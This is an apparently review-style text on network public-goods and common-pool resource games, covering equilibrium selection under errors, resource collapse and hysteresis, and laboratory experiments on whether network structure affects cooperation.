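If the cost c of the good is at most half of V, its value to one person, all equilibria survive. In the car-sharing example, only the wasteful equilibrium survives once c exceeds two thirds of V. Where nobody has more than four neighbours, only the equilibria with the most contributors survive once c reaches 0.8V. With logit errors, a high cost therefore leads to waste, because contributors then lose little by stopping.

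### Pair games on the same links

In the pairwise version, each pair of neighbours plays a two-person best-shot game. Both get V if at least one of them contributes, and a contributor loses c in each game. A player makes the same choice in all its games, so contributing raises its payoff by V for each free-riding neighbour and lowers it by c for every neighbour. The player therefore contributes if the share of its neighbours who contribute is below 1 − c/V, whereas in the group version it stops if even one neighbour contributes.

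This is an anti-coordination game, in which each of two players wants to do the opposite of the other. Bramoullé (2001), in *Complementarity and Social Networks*, studied such games on networks and showed that they have an exact potential. With the payoffs used here it is minus the sum

(V − c) × (links between two free-riders) + c × (links between two contributors)

Cao and Yang (2012), in *A note on anti-coordination and social interactions*, call this sum the frustration function. It adds up the losses on links whose two players act alike. As errors vanish, logit play selects the states with the least frustration.

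Pairwise and group play differ most when every player is linked to every other. Among 20 such players with c = 0.4V, twelve contribute in the equilibria of the pair games, while one is enough in the best-shot game. Bramoullé found that on fully linked networks the share of players choosing an action is proportional to its relative payoff, as in ordinary economic models of crowding. In the best-shot game, the number of contributors is the same for any cost below V.

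On the car-sharing network with c = 0.4V, the pair games have the same two equilibria as the best-shot game, but it takes fewer breakdowns to leave them. When Ann and Eve are the contributors, one breakdown is enough. If Ann stops, Bob, Cindy and Dan each have one friend who does not contribute, which is enough to make them start, and then Eve stops too. When Bob, Cindy and Dan are the contributors, two of them must fail before Ann and Eve start. In the best-shot game, leaving these equilibria takes two and three breakdowns respectively.

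Breakdowns alone favour the equilibrium with three contributors in both versions, but the agreement does not extend to other errors or other costs:

| Which mistakes happen | Best-shot game | Pair games, c = 0.4V | Pair games, c = 0.6V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only contributors stop | three contributors | three contributors | both equilibria |
| Uniform error | both equilibria | three contributors | two contributors |
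| Logit error | both if c is at most 2V/3, otherwise three contributors | both equilibria | both equilibria |

Under uniform error, the cost determines which equilibrium is selected in the pair games, because it changes how many contributing neighbours a player can have and still want to contribute. At c = 0.6V, one needless contribution by Ann makes Bob, Cindy and Dan stop contributing, and it takes two mistakes to get them to contribute again. In the best-shot game, players want to contribute only when no neighbour does, so the cost does not affect which equilibrium is selected unless errors depend on payoffs.

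Under logit error, the roles are reversed. A square lattice with an even number of players a side is bipartite, meaning that its players can be split into two sets with links only between the sets. Either set can contribute while the other free-rides, and in both cases every link joins a contributor to a free-rider, so there is no frustration. Bramoullé proved that bipartite networks are the only ones on which the states of highest potential do not depend on the payoffs. Pair games on this lattice therefore lead logit players to a chessboard pattern, in which half of them contribute, whatever the cost. In the best-shot game, logit errors single out the chessboard if c is at least 0.8V, but if c is at most 0.5V they leave every equilibrium possible, including the one in which only a fifth of players contribute.

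In pair games on networks with hubs, lowering the cost of contributing can reduce the number of contributors. Bramoullé's example has a core of hubs that are all linked to one another, each with a few followers who have no other links. With four hubs and two followers each, a follower always does the opposite of its hub. When c falls from 0.8V to 0.2V, the number of contributing hubs in the selected equilibria rises from one to three. Each hub that starts contributing lets two followers stop, so the total number of contributors falls from seven to five. In the best-shot game at most one hub can contribute, so there are seven or eight contributors whatever the value of c.

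If c is close enough to V, one contributing neighbour is enough to make a player stop contributing in the pair games too, so they have the same equilibria as the best-shot game. For players with four neighbours, this happens when c exceeds 0.75V. The least frustrated equilibria are then those whose contributors have the most links in total. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, these are also the equilibria with the most contributors, so the pair games and the best-shot game give the same prediction when c is high. The predictions differ on a star. With logit errors, either the hub alone or all the leaves may contribute in the pair games, but only the leaves contribute in the best-shot game if c exceeds half of V.

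Finding the selected equilibrium on a large network can be practically impossible. In 2007 Bramoullé conjectured that minimising frustration is computationally hard even when one action is strongly preferred. Cao and Yang proved this and showed that even a good approximation is hard to find when nobody has more than four neighbours. Finding the best-shot equilibria with the most or the fewest contributors is also hard. In *Optimal Equilibria of the Best Shot Game*, Pin, Dall'Asta and Ramezanpour (2009) study this problem for a planner who wants everyone served by as few contributors as possible.

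### Why the group version has no exact potential

Three players in a row are enough to show that the best-shot game differs from any sum of pair games with a potential. Call them A, B and C, with B in the middle, and let C contribute throughout. A and B start as free-riders and then take turns to change:

| Move | Change in the mover's payoff |
|---|---|
| A starts, with no contributing neighbour | V − c |
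| B starts, although A and C contribute | −c |
| A stops, since B contributes | c |
| B stops, since C contributes | c |

Everyone is back where they began, so an exact potential would return to its starting value and the four changes would sum to zero. Instead they sum to V, because B's choice affects what A gains from contributing, but C already serves B, so A's choice has no effect on B's gain. In the pair games, each player's choice changes the other's gain by the same amount, so the sum is zero.

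Best replies still never cycle, because the best-shot game has the same best replies as another game that has a potential. Bramoullé and Kranton derive this second game from quadratic payoffs, which lower a player's gain from contributing by a fixed amount for each contributing neighbour. In its simplest form, the gain is h minus the number of contributing neighbours, with h between 0 and 1. The potential is then h times the number of contributors, minus the number of links between contributors. It is highest at the equilibria with the most contributors, so logit errors select those at any h. In the original game with a cost below half of V, logit errors do not single out any equilibria. Bramoullé and Kranton warn that games with identical best replies, and hence identical equilibria, can have different stochastically stable states.

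As in Miękisz's game on a ring, this game has no potential because players value the good only in the group centred on themselves. If they valued it in all of their groups, the game would have a potential equal to the players' total earnings, V for each person served minus c for each contributor. Logit players would then tend to serve everyone with as few contributors as possible, whereas breakdowns lead to the opposite.

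### Can one get any equilibrium by choosing the errors?

The results depend so heavily on the errors that they seem to confirm Bergin and Lipman's objection that suitable error rates can select any equilibrium. On the 20-player network, for example, a modeller could select the equilibrium with the fewest contributors by assuming that players hardly ever err once they reach it.

Error rates have to shrink at different speeds in different states to change which states are selected, and the exponent m makes this happen. Bergin and Lipman note that a fixed ratio, such as errors being ten times as common in one state as in another, leaves the selected states unchanged, because the number of mistakes still determines the selection as errors become rare. They conclude that researchers need to explain why people err before they can use errors to select equilibria.

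Boncinelli and Pin reply that the dependence on errors is an advantage, because it lets the model fit the situation. Contributing often requires effort and equipment that can fail, while free-riding requires neither, so in such cases it is reasonable to assume that contributors err much more often. Their assumption is also much more restrictive than Bergin and Lipman's. Each action has one error rate, the same in every state, so a modeller cannot adjust the rates to select whichever equilibrium they prefer.

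This reply is convincing for cars and other equipment, where one could measure how often contributors fail. It is weaker when the mistakes are errors of judgement, because nothing outside the model then fixes m. The logit rule derives m from the cost and the benefit, but it assumes that people avoid mistakes in proportion to what they lose by them. Economists have tried to explain why people would do this. According to *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005), van Damme and Weibull assumed in 1998 that players can control their errors at a cost, which they weigh against the payoffs at stake. The usual selection result for two-player coordination games then still holds. The 2005 paper argues that this result doesn't require a cost of control, only that players consider what they would lose by a mistake.

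*Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, shows that when players coordinate with their neighbours, any given pattern of error rates selects the same equilibrium once the population is large enough, because a convention can spread from a small cluster to everyone. Changes don't spread this way in the best-shot game. Boncinelli and Pin prove that after one contributor stops, only that player and its neighbours can change, and that after one free-rider starts contributing, the changes reach at most two steps away. In this game, therefore, a larger population doesn't stop the choice of error rates from affecting which equilibrium is selected.

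### Adjustable contributions and slow convergence

In *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007), players choose how much to provide, not just whether to, and also benefit from what their neighbours provide. Every network still has an equilibrium in which some players provide the good and others free-ride, and on many networks this is the only kind. If what neighbours provide fully replaces a player's own provision, each maximal independent set gives such an equilibrium, in which its members provide all they want and everyone else provides nothing.

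Bramoullé and Kranton also found that a new link can make people worse off overall because, although it gives them access to more of the good, it weakens their incentive to provide it. For example, suppose two hubs in a best-shot game have three followers each, and both hubs contribute. If the hubs become neighbours, one of them stops, and its three followers have to contribute for themselves. The number of contributors rises from two to four, and nobody gets more of the good than before.

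Stability can also be tested with small adjustments instead of rare, large mistakes. According to Bervoets and Faure, an isolated equilibrium of this game is stable under small adjustments only if the contributors form a maximal independent set and every free-rider has at least two contributing neighbours. If a free-rider has only one and that neighbour contributes slightly less, the free-rider makes up the difference, and the neighbour has no reason to raise its contribution again. Many networks have no such equilibrium. But Bervoets and Faure show that a connected set of equilibria is stable if it contains an equilibrium whose contributors form an independent set of the largest possible size. Large sets of contributors therefore have an advantage under small adjustments, as they do under breakdowns.

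Misiak and Dziubiński (2026) studied how long such players take to settle if they make no mistakes and revise one at a time in random order, in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*. Each player wants a total of 1, counts each unit of its neighbours' effort as δ units, with δ between 0 and 1, and provides whatever is missing. Close to a stable equilibrium, the distance from it shrinks exponentially. If no two contributors are neighbours, the distance falls by about 63 per cent per round, where a round is the time in which every player revises once on average. If some contributors are neighbours, the distance is multiplied by about exp(−(1 − δ)) per round, which is a fall of only 1 per cent at δ = 0.99.

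Play can also appear settled when it is not. Take five players in a row with δ = 0.99. The two players at each end may begin to share the work while the middle player does nothing. Each of the four then approaches an effort of about 0.5025, which gives the middle player 0.995, slightly less than the 1 it wants. The middle player starts to contribute only when both pairs are very close to these values, which can take hundreds of rounds. Its neighbours then cut back, until the first, third and fifth players each provide 1 and the other two provide nothing. Misiak and Dziubiński call such an event a reshuffle, and it is one of the main causes of slow convergence in their simulations. A simulation with too loose a stopping rule would wrongly report the two pairs as an equilibrium.

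In their analysis, how fast play settles depends on whether the network contains small parts that settle slowly or are prone to reshuffles, not on the network's eigenvalues, which determine when there is only one equilibrium. A star of five players has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four plus one player with no links, but around δ = 0.5 play slows down greatly only on the ring. For δ above about 0.618, the contributors in any stable equilibrium form separate cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. On a row of players these cliques are single contributors and pairs, and the number of stable equilibria grows by about 24 per cent with each player added, compared with about 32 per cent in the best-shot game.

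Counting the mistakes needed to move from one equilibrium to another makes sense only if the population settles before the next mistake. In the best-shot game each player changes at most twice before play settles, so in a small network the method works even when errors are only moderately rare. When contributions are adjustable and a neighbour's effort is almost as good as one's own, settling can take hundreds of rounds, so errors must be far rarer before we can use stochastic stability to predict what people will do.

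## Harvesting a shared resource: errors, networks and collapse

In a common-pool resource game, players decide how much to take from something they share, such as a pasture or an aquifer, instead of how much to give. A resource is common-pool if it is hard to keep people out and what one user takes is no longer available to the others. Users' mistakes largely cancel out if the return depends only on current effort, but if the resource is a stock that shrinks and regrows, mistakes can help cause a collapse that is hard to reverse.

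### One resource and n users

In the standard game, as Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, set it out, each user i chooses an effort x_i, for instance hours of fishing. Every unit of effort earns the same return, which falls as total effort X rises. In the simplest version the return after costs is a − BX, so user i earns

x_i (a − BX)

Each extra unit of effort lowers the return per unit of effort by B for everyone, but the user who adds it considers only their own loss. In the Nash equilibrium, each user's effort is a/(B(n + 1)). With a = 12, B = 1 and five users, each exerts 2 units of effort, the return is 2 per unit, and together they earn 20. If they cut total effort from 10 to 6, they would earn 36.

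Multiplying out the payoff gives

x_i (a − Bx_i) − B x_i × (effort of user 1) − B x_i × (effort of user 2) − …

with one term for each other user. The group game is therefore exactly a sum of pair games plus a part that depends only on the user's own effort. In each pair game both users lose the same amount, B times the product of their efforts, which gives the whole game a potential:

Φ = aX − B × (sum of squared efforts) − B × (sum of x_i x_j over all pairs)

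This function has a single peak, at the Nash equilibrium. Errors therefore only scatter effort around that equilibrium, whereas in the all-or-nothing game they also affect which equilibrium players reach.

### Errors that cancel

Under the logit rule, a user chooses an effort level with probability proportional to exp(payoff/K). When the others' efforts are fixed, a user's payoff is a parabola in their own effort, so their choices follow a bell curve around the best reply. The long-run distribution of everyone's efforts is proportional to exp(Φ/K) and is also a bell curve, centred on the Nash equilibrium. Both results hold as long as efforts stay away from zero, where users can err in only one direction.

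The covariances of this distribution are K times the inverse of a matrix with 2B on the diagonal and B everywhere else. Each user's effort has variance Kn/(B(n + 1)), and any two users' efforts have covariance −K/(B(n + 1)). Total effort combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so its variance is

[n² − n(n − 1)] × K/(B(n + 1)) = Kn/(B(n + 1))

Total effort therefore varies no more than a single user's effort. Its variance is 0.67K/B with two users and 0.83K/B with five, and it never exceeds K/B. If five users' efforts varied as widely but independently, the variance of the total would be 4.17K/B.

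The errors cancel because users respond to each other. If one of five users exerts one unit too much, the return falls and the other four together cut back by 0.8, so the total rises by only 0.2. At K = 0.3 in the example, total effort is typically within 0.5 of its equilibrium value of 10. This variation lowers average total earnings by 0.25, whereas overuse at equilibrium lowers them by 16.

To compare pairs with larger groups, suppose that several small sources with the same total capacity replace the single one, and that users choose their effort at each source separately. The outcome then depends on the number of users at each source. When every source has two users, total effort is 8, its variance is 0.67K/B, and overuse wastes 11 per cent of the possible earnings. When every source has five, total effort is 10, the variance is 0.83K/B, and overuse wastes 44 per cent. Larger groups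 thus overuse the resource much more, but their errors make total effort only slightly more variable.

### Users who draw on several sources

Many users can draw on several sources and share each one with different people. İlkılıç (2010), in *Networks of common property resources*, models this as a two-sided network that links each city to the water sources it can use. With all parameters set to 1, a city that draws q in total gains q − q²/2. Its cost at each source is its own draw times the total draw from that source.

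Two cities affect each other only through the product of their draws at a source they share, so this game also reduces to pair games and has a potential function. İlkılıç proves that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium on every network. If every city has access to every source, the outcome is the same as with one large source.

When two cities are both linked to the same two sources, each city draws 0.2 from each source. If city 2 loses access to source 1, it draws 0.29 from source 2. City 1 then shifts toward source 1, drawing 0.29 there and 0.14 from source 2.

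Under the logit rule, an error in such a network also affects draws on other links, but the effect shrinks with each step. When city 1 draws 0.08 too much from source 1, it draws on average 0.03 less from source 2, and city 2 then draws 0.01 more from source 2, although it has no access to source 1. İlkılıç shows that draws on neighbouring links are substitutes, so the effect changes sign at each step.

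Errors cancel less fully for users whose equilibrium effort is zero. Suppose that cities 1 and 2 depend on a single source, and that city 3 can use it too but also has two sources of its own. In equilibrium city 3 takes nothing from the crowded source, so its only possible error there is to take some. At K = 0.01 it draws about 0.056 from that source on average, and the total draw rises from 0.50 to about 0.53, further above the efficient amount of 0.40.

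### A stock that grows back

A fishery or an aquifer has a stock that depends on past harvests. In the classic fishery model, which Li and colleagues describe, the stock R, measured as a share of its maximum, changes at the rate

gR(1 − R) − XR

where g is the growth rate and X is total effort. Under constant effort the stock settles at 1 − X/g. The catch per unit of effort is proportional to the stock, so in the long run it falls in a straight line as effort rises, exactly as in the game above. That game therefore describes a regrowing stock if users allow for the long-run effect of their own effort.

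This stock disappears if effort stays above g, but if effort falls while any fish remain, they multiply and the stock returns to its old value. For a collapse to persist after its cause has gone, something else must prevent recovery, and the users' own behaviour can do this.

### A norm that can break down

Tavoni, Schlüter and Levin (2011), in *The survival of the conformist*, model a community that shares a water supply and has agreed on a limit to each user's effort. Contributors keep to the limit, and free-riders exceed it. Contributors refuse to help free-riders, for example by not lending them machinery, and this ostracism becomes more effective as the share p of contributors rises.

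The water stock changes at the rate

dR/dt = c − d(R/R_max)² − ER

where c is the inflow, the middle term is natural outflow, and E is total effort. A user earns their effort times (f/E − w), where f is the community's total output and w is the cost of a unit of effort. Call the resulting incomes π_c for a contributor and π_f for a free-rider. Ostracism costs a free-rider ω(p) × (π_f − π_c)/π_f. Users copy those who are better off, so the share of contributors changes at the rate

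dp/dt = p(1 − p) × [(π_f − π_c)/π_f] × [ω(p) − π_f]

Contribution therefore spreads when ω(p) is greater than a free-rider's income. In the published example, ω(p) = 0.34 × exp(−150e^(−10p)). This value is close to zero when fewer than 30 per cent contribute, 0.12 when half do, and 0.30 when 70 per cent do.

To see the regimes, take this norm with 50 users whose total effort is 0.5 if all contribute and 1.8 if all free-ride. Let output be 10E^0.6 R^0.2, with w = 15, d = 50 and R_max = 200. For three levels of inflow, the equations give:

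| Inflow c | Contributors and stock, low state | Critical mass | Contributors and stock, high state | Users of 50 who must lapse together to leave the high state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17%, 19 | 48% | 85%, 40 | 18 |
| 40 | 5%, 23 | 53% | 78%, 48 | 13 |
| 50 | 0%, 27 | 59% | 71%, 53 | 6 |

At an inflow of 50, the community earns 7.3 in the high state and 0.6 in the low one. Some users free-ride even in the high state, because a well-kept stock makes free-riding more profitable. Everyone would contribute only if free-riders took less than about twice the agreed amount.

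If the inflow now rises slowly, the high state and the critical mass meet and disappear at about 54. Contributors die out, the stock falls from 53 to 30, and total earnings fall from 7.2 to 1.0. Returning the inflow to 50 does not restore the high state, because the low state is stable there too. The low state disappears only when the inflow drops below about 19, and even then contribution can spread only if somebody still contributes. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

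Lade, Tavoni and colleagues (2013), in *Regime shifts in a social-ecological system*, also found that a larger stock can destroy the norm. They explain that it raises free-riders' income by more than contributors', because free-riders put in more effort, and that the extra income eventually outweighs the ostracism. When they held total effort constant, the stock had no sudden shifts, so the collapse depends on users changing their behaviour in response to the stock.

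### How noise enters

Lade and colleagues add random shocks to both the stock and the share of contributors, p. Shocks to the stock have constant size, while shocks to p have variance proportional to p(1 − p) and represent chance in who copies whom. CoMSES Net's *CPNorm* reproduces the version of the model that follows individual users. In that version, some users meet another user at random at the end of each step and may switch strategy if the other is better off.

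Other users respond to a mistake by cutting back in the game without a stock, but under the norm they may copy it. A few lapses in the high state still correct themselves, because the stock shrinks, free-riding becomes less profitable, and users return to the limit. If lapses push the share of contributors below the critical mass, ostracism weakens faster than the income from free-riding falls, and more users start free-riding. At an inflow of 50, about six lapses among 50 users are enough to cause this.

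The tendency to return to the high state also weakens as the collapse approaches, so shocks of the same size produce larger and longer swings. In the simple game, by contrast, the variance of total effort never exceeds K/B. Lade and colleagues tested whether the growing swings could warn of a collapse by simulating one community while gradually raising the inflow and lowering the cost of effort. The standard deviation of the share of contributors rose fairly steadily before the collapse, with a trend score of 0.86, where 1 is an unbroken rise. The score for the stock was 0.68. One simulated run cannot show how often such a signal would raise a false alarm or come too late.

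Variation in the inflow can help or harm cooperation. Tavoni and colleagues argue that it helps contributors because it lowers the average stock, and with it the income from free-riding, while leaving ostracism unchanged. But their argument concerns averages, and one year of high inflow can also end cooperation in a community close to its critical mass. Schlüter, Tavoni and Levin (2016), in *Robustness of norm-driven cooperation in the commons*, found that even a small increase in variability can make cooperation collapse.

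Users can also misjudge one another. In Tavoni and colleagues' model, they infer each other's effort from the size of the harvest, so bad weather or good luck could look like a change in behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that never forgiving a breach is a fragile strategy because one misread fluctuation can end cooperation permanently. Penalties that start small and grow with repeated breaches give users a chance to correct the mistake.

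### More neighbours, stronger norm, deeper trap

In the model so far, everyone can ostracise everyone else. In *Socioecological regime shifts in the setting of complex social interactions*, Sugiarto, Chung and colleagues (2015) place the users on a social network, where only a free-rider's neighbours impose the penalty. According to the review *Network resilience* (2020), reducing the number of links per user weakens the hysteresis and moves the tipping point.

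The example above suggests why. Suppose that each neighbour of a free-rider contributes with probability p, independently of the others, and that ω depends on the share of contributors among those neighbours. Averaging the penalty over all possible neighbourhoods gives:

| Neighbours per user | Inflow above which the norm collapses | Inflow below which the low state disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 36 |
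| 10 | 43 | 28 |
| everyone | 54 | 19 |

When each player has only four neighbours, some free-riders happen to be among contributors and are penalised even when the norm is weak overall, while others escape the penalty even though the norm is strong. This makes the norm's threshold less sharp. With more links, the norm can survive a higher inflow but is much harder to restore after a collapse. The calculation leaves out the clusters of contributors that would form if neighbours copied each other.

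*Networks of climate change* (Holme and Rocha, 2021) reports a finding by Chung and colleagues that more social interaction promotes cooperation once people face pressure from their network to follow a norm. *Public policy design and common property resources* (2024) derives the minimum and maximum share of norm-followers for social networks to influence cooperation.

Without a norm, more links can reduce cooperation. *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game* (Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues, 2021) models players who draw on one stock and copy neighbours with higher immediate earnings. Free-riders earn more than contributors at any given moment, so contributors decline in a well-mixed population. At the harvest rates used in the paper, the stock can last only if more than a quarter of the players contribute. In the paper's larger simulations, networks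 with few links per player sustained more cooperation than the well-mixed model predicts, while densely linked networks behaved much like the well-mixed model.

The norm model also allows a partial comparison between group and pairwise effects. If each contributing neighbour imposed a fixed penalty regardless of the others, the total would be a sum of pairwise penalties, and ω would be proportional to p. Lade and colleagues tried such a norm, together with an outflow proportional to the stock, and the sudden collapse remained but was smaller. As with the sudden onsets in mixtures of pair and three-player games, hysteresis alone is therefore not evidence of a group effect. With a proportional norm, the number of neighbours would not change the average penalty, so links could matter only through clustering.

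### Several populations and many pools

Recent models have more than one community or more than one pool. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) describes several populations that share one stock. Members of each population meet in pairs and choose low or high consumption. One "responsible" population has a policy that rewards low consumption when the stock is low. In the other, "greedy" populations, everybody ends up consuming heavily, and a leader sets the extraction rate to maximise that rate times the long-run stock.

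The stock cannot survive if the greedy populations together extract more than the responsible one can restore. Up to that limit, the leaders play a game much like the one with a single source. Suppose that the responsible population can restore 1, and that its payoffs make the long-run stock 0.5 − 0.41 times total greedy extraction. The symmetric equilibria are then:

| Greedy populations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
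|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total extraction | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Long-run stock | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Vahmian and Paarporn emphasise that the stock can survive however many greedy populations there are. But in this example the margin for error vanishes as their number grows. Suppose the leaders commit to rates that deviate randomly from the equilibrium, giving the total a standard deviation of 0.04. With two populations, the total almost never exceeds the limit of 1. With three it does so in about 2 per cent of cases, with four in 29 per cent, and with five or more in half. Leaders who followed the logit rule and knew the limit would stay further below it, because they would lose their entire income if they crossed it.

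Linking separate stocks can also undermine cooperation. *Cross-scale cooperation enables sustainable use of a common-pool resource* (2019) extends the norm model by letting water flow between two communities' pools. Strong cooperation in one community could destroy cooperation in the other, because the extra water made free-riding there more profitable. In this model, the communities did not adjust their limits to the extra water or influence each other socially.

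Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, give each player a local pool shared with all of their neighbours. Contributors add resources to the pools they belong to, the pools grow up to a limit, and players copy each other by the Fermi rule. Each player also has a private stock of resources and must hold at least one unit per pool to contribute, so a player with three neighbours needs four units and a hub with 39 neighbours needs 40. Players who run down their stock cannot contribute even if they would copy a contributor, which Oin and colleagues call a poverty trap.

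In this model, dividing the contents of the pools equally drives both contribution and resources to almost nothing. Dividing them in proportion to contributions keeps about half of the players contributing but creates great inequality, with a Gini coefficient (0 for perfect equality, 1 for maximum inequality) of about 0.65. Oin and colleagues instead trained a reinforcement learning program to set the shares. On scale-free networks it raised contribution to nearly 100 per cent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. They then extracted a simpler rule from it, which protects players with few links from poverty, rewards contributions by players with a moderate number of links, and redistributes resources away from hubs.

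Neither 2026 study compares its shared stock or pools with separate two-user ones under the same errors. The exact comparison between pairs and groups covers only the game without a stock, and the proportional norm covers only the penalties. In the model of Oin and colleagues, such a test would put a pool on every link instead of around every player, while keeping the growth rate, the noise and the number of units a player needs to contribute the same. It would show how much of the collapse under equal shares comes from group size and how much from the poverty trap.

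## Experiments with people on networks: how often they err and whether structure matters

In most laboratory experiments, the shape of the network has little or no effect on how much people contribute. One reason is that people change their choices far more often than most models of imitation assume. Another is that many people respond to what their neighbours do rather than what their neighbours earn.

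### Sixteen students on a lattice

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) measured how people copy one another in a pairwise prisoner's dilemma. They had 400 biology students play in groups of 16 for 25 rounds. In 15 groups, each student had the same four neighbours throughout, on a 4 × 4 lattice whose opposite edges join. In the other 10, a computer reshuffled the positions every round. Each round, a student made one choice for all four games, then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. In each game, two contributors earned €0.30 each and two free-riders €0.10 each. If only one contributed, the free-rider earned €0.40 and the contributor nothing.

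About 70 per cent of students contributed in the first round in both treatments, and contributions then tended to fall. Fixed neighbours made no significant difference.

The researchers compared 5,760 decisions with a rule that allows no errors, in which each player adopts the choice of the highest earner among themselves and their four neighbours. At the start, 38 per cent of decisions did not fit this rule. This share shrank by about 4 per cent a round, which brings it to roughly 16 per cent by the last decision.

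If departures from the rule come from random choice, players choose at random twice as often as they depart from the rule, because a random choice matches the rule half the time. In the model that Traulsen and colleagues fitted, players therefore choose at random 76 per cent of the time at first and about 31 per cent at the end.

This much randomness removes the benefit of a lattice, which helps contributors only if clusters of them last. If a contributor and its four neighbours would all keep contributing by following the rule, the chance that all five do so in the next round is 0.62 to the fifth power, or 9 per cent, at the initial error rate, and 43 per cent at the final rate. When the researchers simulated the game with their measured error rates, fixed and random neighbours gave almost the same results.

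Players also switched when they had nobody to copy. Contributors whose neighbours all contributed switched to free-riding 28 per cent of the time (based on only 45 cases), and free-riders whose neighbours all free-rode started contributing 25 per cent of the time (based on 1,400 cases).

Traulsen and colleagues also fitted the Fermi rule to the decisions of players who had a neighbour to copy. With payoffs in euros, their estimate corresponds to a noise K of about 0.83. At that noise level, a contributor who earns €0.40 less than a free-riding neighbour would copy that neighbour with probability 0.62, only somewhat above chance. Two players who both contribute each earn €0.20 more than if both free-ride, so K is about four times this gain. In the pairwise simulations on the square lattice, contributors did best when K was about a third of the gain.

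These estimates count as error everything that imitation does not explain, and some of it was probably deliberate. Traulsen and colleagues point out that a player surrounded by contributors may free-ride on purpose to earn the highest possible payoff before somebody else does. Behaviour also depends on what players can see. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, groups of 16 played a similar game for 50 rounds, and some of them saw only their neighbours' choices. Players who also saw their neighbours' earnings copied the more successful ones, and did so more often when the gap in earnings was larger.

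### When a fixed network does help

The payoffs in the 2010 experiment were also unfavourable to contributors. Each paid €0.10 to give a neighbour €0.30, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3. With four neighbours, the weak-selection rule for death-birth updating requires a ratio above 4 on a large network and above 7 on a lattice of 16 players. The theory so gives no reason to expect fixed neighbours to help in this game, even among players who rarely explore.

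Rand and co-authors later found that fixed networks can promote contribution. According to *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, experiments show this benefit when the ratio is 6 and each player has two neighbours, but not when the ratio is 2. Simulated players who learned from their own payoffs showed the same pattern.

Hou, She and colleagues (2025), in *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*, compare the two experiments and describe both as meeting the condition that the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, but the payoffs of Traulsen and colleagues do not meet it. The comparison does show that players explore more in one direction than the other, which most models leave out. Traulsen's players switched spontaneously from contributing to free-riding more often than the reverse, and Rand's players did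 the opposite. In Rand's experiment, switches to free-riding were also more common when the ratio was too low for contribution to spread.

Hou and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes try the other strategy for a while and keep it if it earns them more. A short trial favours free-riding, because the player immediately saves the cost of contributing. During a longer trial, neighbours have time to copy a new contributor, so contributing may earn the player more. In most versions of the model, this exploration makes it harder for contribution to spread. But if players explore less when they earn more, as Bergin and Lipman suggested people might, exploration breaks up groups of free-riders more than groups of contributors. In one such case with four neighbours, the required ratio fell below 2.

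### A lattice against a network with hubs

Imitation models predict that, in pair games, hubs help contributors much more than any lattice does. Gracia-Lázaro and co-authors tested this in 2012. According to *Gender Differences in Cooperation*, the players were 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, leaving about 600 for a network where some had many more neighbours than others. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reports that contribution fell from about 60 per cent to about 35 per cent on both networks.

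*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) offers an explanation based on a model in which some people always contribute, some never do, and the rest are "moody conditional cooperators", whose choice depends on how many neighbours contributed and on what they did last time. In this model, people contribute equally often on very different networks and when the population is well mixed.

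A simpler version, without the moods, shows how this can happen. Suppose that people contribute with probability 0.2 if none of their neighbours contributed last round and 0.6 if all of them did, and that the probability rises linearly with the share who did. If everyone contributes with probability one third, each person's probability in the next round is 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3, which is again one third. This holds for hubs and for people with a single neighbour, so contribution settles at the same level on every network. A population that starts at 60 per cent goes to 44, 38 and 35 per cent in the next three rounds.

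Hubs have special influence when people imitate high earners, but they lose it when people respond only to the share of contributors around them. Who occupies the hubs can still matter if people differ. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports experiments with ultimatum games, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and another accepts or rejects the offer. The researchers first identified the responders who cared most about fairness, and offers became fairer when these people occupied the hubs.

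Structure can fail to matter in coordination games as well. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, had people play a stag hunt, a game with one equilibrium that is risky but better for everyone and another that is safe but worse. Simulations had suggested that tightly knit networks would reach the better equilibrium more often than random ones, but in the experiment they did not. The simulations matched the experiment once the simulated players followed the rule that people had used, which was not a simple best reply.

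### Groups of six on five networks

*Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2010) is the best-known test with group games. Suri and Watts recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game had 24 players with five neighbours each and lasted ten rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute, then earned 0.4 points for each point contributed within a single group of six, made up of the player and their five neighbours.

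The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, in which all of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, to a random network where hardly any are. Across 23 games, contributions declined in much the same way on all five, and the researchers found no significant difference between the networks in any round. With only three to eight games per network, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as imitation models produce.

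Suri and Watts then replaced four players in each game with computer players that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing, placed so that nearly every human had exactly one of them as a neighbour. People responded to these neighbours, contributing more when they were generous and less when they were selfish. Links between neighbours made their contributions more alike, but this helped selfish behaviour as much as generous behaviour, so tightly knit networks had no higher contributions overall.

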